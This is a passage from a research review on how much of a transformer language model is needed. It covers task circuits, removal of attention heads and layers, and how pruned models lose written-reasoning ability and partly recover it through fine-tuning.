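The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three edges and is 87% accurate. It runs from the token embeddings through the first MLP to one head and then to the output. That head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers. Since the circuit gives it no information about where to attend, it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the logit of each name in the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so this would lower "John" more and leave "Mary" with the higher logit. If so, the circuit gets the right answer from how often each name occurs, without the signals that direct the name movers in the full model.

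Other differences between circuits have little effect on what they do. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. The circuits had different edges but worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So one mechanism can look like several when searches happen to keep different nonessential edges.

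### Transformers trained with few weights

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to interpret because each component takes part in many computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this by training models on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. They then pruned the models separately for each of 20 simple tasks, replacing the removed activations with their averages. At the same task loss, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from an ordinary model with similar overall performance.

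One circuit, which closes a string with the matching quotation mark, has only nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects the opening mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Removing the circuits from the full model severely damaged performance on their tasks.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting failures on inputs that the search did not use is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good score after pruning.

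Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models for the same ability, and a model of fixed size gets worse as it is made sparser. This is evidence against the idea that most weights in an ordinary model do nothing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. A weight that is unnecessary for one task may therefore be useful for several others.

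A later replication with models trained on short stories also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But it showed that pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model never learned. In one nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. Pruning found a circuit for this task that was more than 95% accurate and used about 30 neurons and channels, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

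Circuits for real tasks could also behave differently from the full model. In one test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Pruning used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also get the answer right by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second person's. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

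Part of the problem is that the model rescales the residual stream. Pruning shrinks the vectors in the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, and a few weak contributions can look sufficient for the task. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. These experiments set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which usually gave larger and possibly more faithful circuits. The criticism therefore applies more to the pruning method than to sparse training.

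### Whether other tasks need the rest

Suppose each task needs 4% of a model's edges. If every task used the same 4%, the other 96% would be unnecessary. But if each task used its own random 4%, 20 tasks would leave 44% of the edges unused, and 100 tasks would leave less than 2%. So even if each task needs few edges, whether most of the model is redundant depends on how much the tasks' circuits overlap.

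Li and Subramani measured how much of a model one task uses, for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. They estimated the importance of every component on each example and called the top 10% that example's circuit. A task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits were consistent within a task but not specific to it. A task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of the circuit for a single example of that task. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped by 56% (the number of components in both divided by the number in either), so removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, including 14 of the model's 28 MLPs.

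The pattern reversed for individual neurons inside the MLPs. The task's circuit covered only 3.9% of an example's circuit, but removing it reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. Different tasks thus use the same MLPs but largely different neurons within them. Keeping only the neurons needed for one task would damage others, even though the tasks appear to share most of their parts when whole MLPs are compared.

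The large overlap between whole components does not show that the rest of the model is redundant. Li and Subramani chose the 10% cut-off in advance and tested whether removing the circuit did harm, not whether the model could work without the other 90%. A shared component also differs from a duplicate, because removing an MLP that several tasks depend on can damage all of them, whereas removing one of two duplicates should damage none.

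Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a similar division in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Ablating one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

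The neurons for language tasks were the most specialised. Ablating them reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. These neurons would therefore seem unnecessary on a benchmark of only reasoning problems, although the ablated models made more grammatical errors.

The separation between tasks is only partial. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated groups of features, which are patterns of activity that represent particular concepts. Removing the features for country facts left accuracy on most other tasks near 100%, but removing the features for changing verb forms reduced accuracy on every task, to as low as 62–73%.

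The neuron comparisons may also miss much of what tasks share. Li and Subramani identified important neurons by comparing prompts with different answers, as did Han and colleagues. This method does not count neurons that are needed for both prompts and contribute equally to each, so it mainly finds neurons that help decide between the answers. A small model for one task could leave out many of the neurons that decide answers in other tasks, but it would still need the uncounted components that both prompts use.

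## Removal experiments on attention heads

Circuit studies show how little of a model is needed for one task. Researchers test how much a model can lose while keeping its general performance by removing components and running standard benchmarks. In recent language models, they could switch off about 12% of attention heads on each question of a broad exam with almost no loss of accuracy. Other tests show that many of the heads whose removal has little effect on benchmark scores still have some function.

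### Head pruning in 2019

Two studies from 2019 found that many attention heads could be removed from translation models. These models have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. The usual measure of quality is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned an English–Russian model with 48 encoder heads. They gave each head a gate, continued training with a penalty on open gates, and removed the heads whose gates closed. With 10 heads left, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU on a standard translation dataset. On film subtitles, a model with four heads left lost 0.25 BLEU. The last heads to be removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

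The encoder's other weights could adapt during this extra training, and some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The result therefore shows that an encoder with ten heads can translate about as well as one with 48, but the 38 removed heads may have been useful before the pruning. When Voita and colleagues also pruned the decoder, the pruned models scored up to 0.5 BLEU higher than models trained from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer.

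Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. In an English–French model, they set one encoder head at a time to zero. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and four of those improved it.

Removing many heads together did much more harm. Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads by estimated importance and removed the least important first. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without noticeable damage. BERT, an early language model tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, could lose 40%. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply. More than 90% of the heads in the translation model's encoder had seemed dispensable one at a time, but removing 80% of the encoder's heads together cut the score from 36 BLEU to about 30. Many heads must have been duplicating or compensating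 for one another, or making small contributions that added up.

### Counting inactive heads in current models

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for heads that write too little to matter. They tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared twelve scores for inactivity, made up of six measures and a version of each that is relative to the other heads in the layer:

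- the average attention to the first token;
- how narrowly the head concentrates its attention;
- the norm of the first token's value vector;
- the average norm of all the value vectors;
- the norm of the head's output at the last token;
- the average norm of the head's output over all tokens.

The last measure worked best in its relative version. For head h on a text of N tokens, with output oₕ(t) at token t, it is

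aₕ = (1/N) Σₜ ‖oₕ(t)‖, divided by the mean of a over all heads in the same layer.

Suppose a layer has four heads whose average output norms are 0.2, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. Their mean is 1.0, so the first head scores 0.2, and a threshold of 0.3 would mark only that head as inactive.

The researchers tested the scores on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. On every question, they scored all the heads afresh and zeroed those that passed the threshold for inactivity. They varied the threshold to remove up to about 30% of heads and recorded the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original:

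| Model | Heads removed, using attention to first token | Heads removed, using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 1.7% | 19.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B DPO | 2.1% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.4% | 14.4% |
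| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The SFT, DPO and Instruct versions were trained further to follow instructions. On average, attention to the first token missed 7.6% of all heads, more than half of those the other scores found. The 12.2% is slightly optimistic because it uses the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen on MMLU itself. Still, the relative output norm alone was the best score for eight of the 14 models.

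Attention to the first token is a poor guide to which heads can be removed, partly because the attention sink is not always the first token. OLMo 2 7B has a second sink later in the text, and the sink in Qwen 2.5 7B tends to be the second token. The score also changes with the benchmark. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at 7.7% of a head's attention on MMLU but 26.5% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The marked heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. With the relative output norm, the thresholds and the layers containing the marked heads were similar on both benchmarks.

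However, many of the removed heads still produced output. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, marking 15% of heads as inactive on MMLU required a threshold of 0.457, so a head could count as inactive with almost half the output of the average head in its layer. The 19.5% of heads that could be removed from this model must include some with even larger outputs. The 12% average is therefore the share of heads whose output isn't needed for MMLU, and the share with almost no output is probably smaller.

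The share was higher on two other benchmarks, at 21% on PIQA and 14% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Both offer only two options, so a model that guesses gets 50% right, compared with 25% on MMLU. The same loss of ability therefore lowers the score by fewer points, which may explain part of the difference.

### Removal on one input and permanent pruning

Even if 12% of heads can be zeroed on each question, the share that can be deleted permanently may be smaller, because the sets of zeroed heads, like the circuits for different tasks, may overlap only partly. If 120 of a model's 1,000 heads are inactive on a history question and 120 on a chemistry question, but only 60 are inactive on both, only those 60 are safe to delete. Testing more questions could reduce the number to zero.

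The set of inactive heads changes with the input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tracked the heads of OLMo 2 7B Instruct as each of three texts grew longer, and found that heads switched between active and inactive. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found a Llama 2 head that was dormant on Wikipedia text but active on computer code.

The experiment also doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the model, because the best score requires computing a head's output before deciding whether to discard it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that a future model could use a router to choose which heads to run, as mixture-of-experts models already do with experts. They tested only multiple-choice questions, which need a single pass through the model. When a model writes a long answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so wrongly zeroing one head can make all the later tokens worse.

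### Model size and fine-tuning

In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of inactive heads did not rise with model size, although a rise might be expected if large models keep their scores because they have more spare parts. The smallest model could lose 14.4% of its heads, the three middle ones 7.5–8.8%, and the largest 11.0%. The largest model still has more inactive heads in total because it has more heads.

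Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also compared how the scores were distributed across each model's heads. The four Qwen models with up to seven billion parameters had similar distributions, but the 14-billion-parameter model differed from them on most of the scores. The researchers suggest that larger models may specialise their heads differently. However, the comparison included only one model of that size, so the difference could also come from another detail of its training.

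Fine-tuning hardly changed the distributions of output sizes, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it preserves how the heads behave. But the share of removable heads often changed a lot. It rose from 8.3% to between 19% and 21% in OLMo 2 7B, and fell from 17.1% to 11.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Models with nearly the same distribution of output sizes can therefore have very different shares of removable heads. Some of the change may also be noise, since a small shift in accuracy near the 1% limit can greatly change how many heads count as removable.

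### Permanently removing sink heads

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the same heads for every input. They ranked heads by their average attention to the first token on MMLU questions, then zeroed the output weights of the highest-ranked ones. They left the first and last layers intact and did not retrain the models. The multiple-choice column below gives the average accuracy on eight benchmarks, where guessing would score about 34%. Perplexity was measured on Wikipedia text.

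| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity | Multiple choice | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 10.21 | 64.8% | 39.2% |
| | 12.5% | 11.27 | 64.1% | 26.3% |
| | 25% | 16.03 | 62.4% | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 10.18 | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| | 12.5% | – | – | 66.7% |
| | 25% | 13.61 | 69.4% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7.71 | 67.3% | 49.1% |
| | 12.5% | 11.25 | 66.9% | 44.5% |
| | 25% | 20.55 | 63.1% | – |
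| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 17.31 | 64.9% | 86.1% |
| | 12.5% | 19.87 | 64.3% | 31.7% |
| | 25% | 34.87 | 60.2% | – |

With 12.5% of heads removed, the three models with multiple-choice results lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In each case, choosing which heads to remove by their attention to the first token preserved accuracy better than two standard methods, one based on weight size and the other on both weights and activations.

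Removing 25% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average accuracy by only 4.2 points but raised its perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55. The typical probability the model gave to the correct next token therefore fell by more than 60%. A multiple-choice test can miss such damage because it only checks whether the right option is more probable than the wrong ones. If pruning halves the probability of all four options, the model's answer stays the same. The average also hides differences between benchmarks, since accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8% on PIQA but from 65.3% to 52.4% on MMLU.

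Perplexity is not a reliable substitute for these tests. The method that uses weights and activations gave Llama a much lower perplexity (10.75) at the same pruning ratio, but Llama's multiple-choice average was only 57.2%.

Tests that require written answers showed losses that did not appear in multiple-choice tests. Qwen3 4B kept almost all its multiple-choice accuracy after losing 12.5% of its heads, but its score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma 3 4B's score for summarising long government reports fell from 0.270 to 0.140. The damage varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B, for example, kept 93% of its GSM8K score.

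Sok and colleagues call sink heads "dumping grounds" for unneeded attention. As evidence, they removed heads one at a time and found that removing those with the highest sink scores hardly affected performance on MMLU. But the 2019 experiments had already shown that a head can seem dispensable when it alone is removed and still matter when others are missing.

Some sink heads are important even on their own. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found a head in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B that attends overwhelmingly to the first token. Zeroing this head lowered accuracy by 47 percentage points on programming tests and by 13 on general benchmarks. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that, in models that handle several kinds of media, removing heads with similarly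 high sink scores could either improve or reduce performance. Its explanation is that the value vectors of sink tokens can carry useful information.

### Heads that general benchmarks do not need

General benchmarks can also miss heads that are vital for a particular skill. Bair and colleagues looked for such heads by zeroing many random sets of heads and measuring the model's accuracy each time. They then fitted the formula

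accuracy ≈ baseline + sum of xⱼ over the removed heads,

where xⱼ is the estimated effect of removing head j. The fitting method pushes most of the estimates to zero, so only a few heads stand out. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the search needed only 100 evaluations. A search that tests every remaining head before each of five removals would need about 5,000.

Zeroing the five heads that mattered most for mathematics lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points, but its average on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, by only 1.0 point. Two of the five caused most of the damage. Earlier work had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing five heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 60.5 points and the average on the general benchmarks again by 1.0 point.

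The five heads were not enough for the model to do mathematics. When Bair and colleagues kept a task's most important heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

Finding a fact in a long text also depends on a few heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that fewer than 5% of heads do this in the models it examined. Removing them made retrieval fail, whereas removing random other heads did not affect it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) found a set of heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that matters more for retrieval. Removing 32 of these heads, about 3% of the model's total, made the model fail almost completely at finding a fact in a long text. Removing the 32 heads that ranked highest by the earlier method did much less harm, and only eight heads were in both sets. All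 these heads could easily seem unimportant on benchmarks with short questions.

### Redundant heads and memorised text

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, tested whether heads that can be removed without lowering benchmark scores have other functions. They used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and two Pythia models (2.8 and 6.9 billion). They gave every head an on/off gate and trained only the gates, penalising open gates and any increase in loss on Wikipedia text. They then checked whether the pruned models could still recite passages from their training data. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

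| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Recited before | Recited after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 5,540 | 473 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 20,000 | 2,875 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 20,000 | 3,500 |

Removing the heads improved perplexity on Wikipedia text but damaged the model's recall of memorised passages. At least some of the heads had therefore been contributing on text that the benchmark did not include.

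Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads suppressed recitation about as well, which suggests that the original heads were not specialised for memory. After the random removals, GPT-2 XL still recited 330 passages and the Pythia models recited 4,326 and 4,751. These removals also severely damaged general performance, raising GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 146.82. Choosing the heads carefully therefore preserved performance on Wikipedia text but not exact recall.

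Exact recall is a strict test, which may be why so many different removals disrupt it. If each of 32 tokens had an independent 93% chance of staying correct, the model would recall the whole passage correctly only about 10% of the time. A small disturbance could therefore stop a model from reciting a passage even if the passage is still stored.

Pruning had a substantial effect on memorised text, though. In GPT-2 XL, it reduced the average logit gap between the model's first and second choices of token from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on passages the model had not memorised. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro point out that this doesn't establish how the heads support recall. They also did not compare the memorised passages with other text that was equally easy to predict, so the larger drop may occur on highly predictable text in general.

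Which heads counted as redundant also depended on the benchmark. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they could remove fewer heads. They removed 558 heads from GPT-2 XL instead of 729, and the model still reproduced 1,133 passages. Its accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 61.3% to 61.5%.

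## Removal experiments on whole layers

Removing a whole layer, both its attention heads and its MLP, is a simple way to speed up a model. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* found that Llama 3.1 8B generated text 1.3 times as fast with a quarter of its layers removed. Models pruned this heavily can still answer most of the multiple-choice questions they could answer before, but they lose much more of their ability to write out correct solutions.

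### How to choose the layers

Most methods remove the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least. The standard measure is block influence, which *ShortGPT* (2024) introduced. As Sok and colleagues write it, the block influence of layer l is

BIₗ = 1 − average over tokens of (xₗ · xₗ₊₁) / (‖xₗ‖ ‖xₗ₊₁‖),

where xₗ is the stream entering the layer and xₗ₊₁ is the stream leaving it. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

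Suppose the residual stream has norm 8 and the layer adds a perpendicular update of norm 1. The new stream has norm √65, so the cosine similarity is 8/√65 ≈ 0.992 and the block influence is about 0.008. A perpendicular update of norm 8 would score 0.29. An update of any size that only lengthens the stream scores zero, although it makes the outputs of later layers smaller relative to the stream.

Most middle layers in the models that *FoldGPT* (2024) examined had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which means a block influence below 0.1. *ShortGPT* removed the layers with the lowest block influence, cutting about 25% of a model's parameters while keeping up to about 90% of its performance.

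A variant compares the stream before and after a run of consecutive layers and removes the run that changes it least. Small updates add up slowly in this measure. If 16 layers each add a perpendicular update of norm 1 to a stream of norm 8, the whole run scores only 0.11. A simpler rule removes the layers just before the final one, without measuring anything.

No single rule for choosing which layers to remove suits every model. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that similar layers tend to be neighbours in Llama, OLMo and Mistral models but are spread throughout the network in Qwen3. When they used block influence to choose seven of the 36 layers in Qwen3 8B and removed them without retraining, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.7 to 231. It rose only to 22 when they grouped similar layers and removed some from each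 group. They also warn that two layers with similar inputs need not perform the same function.

### Small changes with large effects

A layer can be essential even if it barely changes the stream's direction. Suppose a layer writes +0.1 in an otherwise unused direction if the answer to a question is yes, and −0.1 if it is no. If the stream has norm 8, the layer's block influence is about 0.00008. But a later layer could multiply the ±0.1 by 100, and the resulting +10 or −10 can decide the answer.

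Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) call this a snowball effect in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. They prove that, for any set of distinct labelled texts and any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer that classifies every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has that score. Removing that layer makes the transformer get every text wrong. The other layers score higher because they make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

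The proof uses a transformer constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often this happens in trained models. But layer 16 of OLMo seems to be a real case, since it has a very low block influence, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues also compared block influence with the loss of accuracy for the 28 middle layers of three models. The correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important, and including them might have raised the correlations. But engineers mostly choose which layers to remove from among the middle ones, where block influence predicts the loss of accuracy poorly.

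Hinostroza and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy directly. Their method tests removing each layer in turn, permanently deletes the one whose absence hurts accuracy least, and repeats the process on the smaller model. Pruning a quarter of Llama 3 8B this way took 4.6 hours on average, compared with nine minutes for block influence. Without retraining, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 70.0% to 65.0% with their method and to 60.1% with block influence.

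The result depended heavily on the text used to choose the layers. The 65.0% came from choosing them with training questions from all eight tests. Choosing them by accuracy on general web text gave 50.2%, and choosing separate layers for each test gave 67.5%. The effect of removing a layer can also depend on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but by about 1% on a programming dataset.

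Fine-tuning after pruning makes the choice of layers less important. With a quarter of the layers removed, a random choice did about as well after fine-tuning as either method. With half removed, the choice still mattered. Choosing by accuracy scored 42%, block influence 31% and a random choice 21%, where guessing scores zero. If removing random layers works about as well, a fine-tuned model's success is only weak evidence that the missing layers were unused. The same applies to the translation models that Voita and colleagues retrained.

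In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found that a simple choice of which layers to remove works well with fine-tuning. They removed the final layers, then retrained only the last three remaining layers and the output matrix. This beat more elaborate methods by 2% to 19% on three Llama models.

### Removing up to half the layers

The best-known evidence that transformers can do without many of their layers comes from *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, removing the consecutive layers that changed the residual stream least. They then "healed" each model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on at most 328 million tokens of web text, a tiny fraction of the amount used in the original training.

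Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing

- 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models;
- 35% in Mistral 7B;
- 25% in Phi-2;
- 20% in Qwen models.

Llama 2 70B could lose up to about 40 of its 80 layers before its score collapsed. A test of yes/no questions about a passage gave a similar pattern.

By contrast, the loss on ordinary text after healing rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed, even at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. The missing layers had therefore been improving predictions, even where removing them hardly changed MMLU accuracy. This is expected, since the curse of depth reduces the late layers' contribution without eliminating it.

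Llama 2 70B's scores on two other tests fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues began removing layers. These were GSM8K, a mathematics test, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. The researchers suggest that early layers store knowledge and later ones carry out more complex computations such as reasoning.

Alternatively, late layers may matter whenever a model has to write many tokens. Gromov and colleagues tested this by asking for written reasoning before each MMLU answer, and the score again stayed flat at first as layers were removed. However, written reasoning lowered the full model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so this is a poor test of whether pruning damages reasoning.

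The early losses also partly reflect the choice of layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B and used accuracy to choose which layers to remove, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they had removed 22% of the layers. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed after two removals.

Experiments that remove one layer at a time give some support to the division between knowledge and reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B needed only its first few layers to look up a value stored under a given key. But on GSM8K, Qwen3 8B also depended on middle and late layers, and removing some of them lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. One of these layers, number 35, appears to be the model's last. Removing the last layer disrupts the step that produces the output,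 so this drop doesn't show that the layer does the reasoning.

The critical layers also differ between models. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* tested the removal of single layers. Removing some early layers of Qwen 2.5 7B or some late layers of Llama 3.1 8B had little effect on written mathematics, programming or summaries. Removing certain other layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, while summaries of news articles stayed largely stable.

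### Recovering written answers

In the same paper, the researchers also measured how much ability fine-tuning can restore. They removed about a quarter of the layers, chosen by block influence, then trained the pruned model on the full model's answers to about 90,000 prompts, a form of distillation. The table gives the share of the full model's score that each pruned model kept. The multiple-choice column averages seven tests, and the written column averages GSM8K, two programming tests and a summarisation test.

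| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.5% | 46.8% |

The researchers then trained pruned models on GSM8K itself, using eight answers from the full model for each training problem and updating all the weights. Llama's accuracy on new problems rose from 0.9% to a peak of 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen reached 65.2% (89.4% before pruning) and Mistral reached 11.3% (46.1% before pruning). Wrong training answers may explain part of Mistral's shortfall, since only 43% of its training answers were correct. They are less likely to explain the shortfalls of Llama and Qwen, whose training answers were 86% and 94% correct.

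After training on the 90,000 general answers, Llama had already scored 60.1% on GSM8K and Mistral about 18%, both higher than these peaks. The training that should have suited the test best therefore gave worse results for two of the three models.

More training on general prompts helped some abilities and hurt others. With one million answers instead of 90,000, Qwen kept 54% of its GSM8K score, up from 33%, but its result on one of the programming tests fell from 40% to 26%. The average for written answers rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%. Removing fewer layers was more effective than adding training. Llama kept 86% of its performance on written answers after losing two layers.

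The researchers designed their main experiments for a single graphics processor and say that the results do not prove recovery impossible. They think recovery may need much more computation or several stages of training. The method of recovery also matters. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) gave pruned models more capacity during the repair stage and produced better written answers than comparable repair methods after both 25% and 50% pruning.

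### Arithmetic and parentheses

After pruning, written solutions could get worse simply because small errors build up over many tokens. To test this, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* used arithmetic questions with a one-digit answer, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked only whether the right digit was the most probable next token. Across three models, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and rose to 51.1% after fine-tuning. Because the models had to predict only one token, accumulated errors cannot explain the loss.

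At each stage, Qwen scored 15 to 16 percentage points lower when it wrote its answers freely than on the single-token test. Its single-token scores were 96% before pruning, 37% after pruning and 74% after fine-tuning, while its scores for freely written answers were 80%, 22% and 59%.

In another test, the model had to supply the missing final closing bracket (round, square or curly) in 200 Python expressions. Qwen's accuracy fell from 85% to 40% after pruning, and fine-tuning raised it only to 49.5%. Choosing at random among the three brackets would give about 33%, so the pruned model had lost most of this ability.

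After pruning, most of the additional errors in mathematics were logical rather than arithmetic. A language model classified 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the full Qwen model and 100 from the pruned and fine-tuned one. The share with only an arithmetic error rose from 14% to 23%, while the share with only a logical error stayed at about two-thirds. Because the pruned model made nearly seven times as many errors overall, arithmetic errors rose from about 1.5 to 16 per 100 problems, and logical errors from about 7 to 47.

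The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning needs other skills besides arithmetic and brackets. They also caution that single-layer removal tests can be used to identify possible failures, but not to predict the effect of removing several layers.

### Long reasoning

Small losses add up in long solutions, as they do in the exact recall of memorised passages. If pruning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of getting all 100 steps right falls from 90% to 37%.

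In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two models that write long chains of reasoning, Qwen3 8B and s1.1 7B, and gave the models between 512 and 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Qwen3 8B still became more accurate with longer reasoning after losing one layer, but when it lost two or three, its accuracy fell sharply and soon stopped improving with length. Removing just one layer from s1.1 7B substantially weakened the benefit of longer reasoning. Qwen3's score on MMLU, by contrast, declined only gradually as layers were removed.

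The pruned models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted a solution as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. In s1.1 7B, removing one layer chosen by block influence raised the share of looping solutions from 30% to 83%. In Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 10% to 40% after one removal and to 100% after two.

Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions stopped nearly all the loops but did not restore the accuracy. On one competition problem whose answer is 110, the pruned s1.1 7B first repeated a single sentence about divisibility. After fine-tuning, it wrote an orderly but wrong solution and answered 5. The fine-tuned model also checked its work about as often as the original, 2.3 times per solution compared with 2.2, so its reasoning looked careful even though its results had recovered less. Wang and colleagues note that retraining on a much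 larger scale might restore the lost ability.

Some of the lost accuracy may be easier to recover. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) found that moderately pruned reasoning models often reached the right answer but then looped instead of stopping. Steering their internal activations towards stopping recovered part of the lost accuracy without retraining. In those cases, the model had found the answer without the removed parts but needed them to finish. Wang and colleagues had less success with simpler remedies such as penalties for repetition, which usually made their pruned models worse.

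### Effective depth

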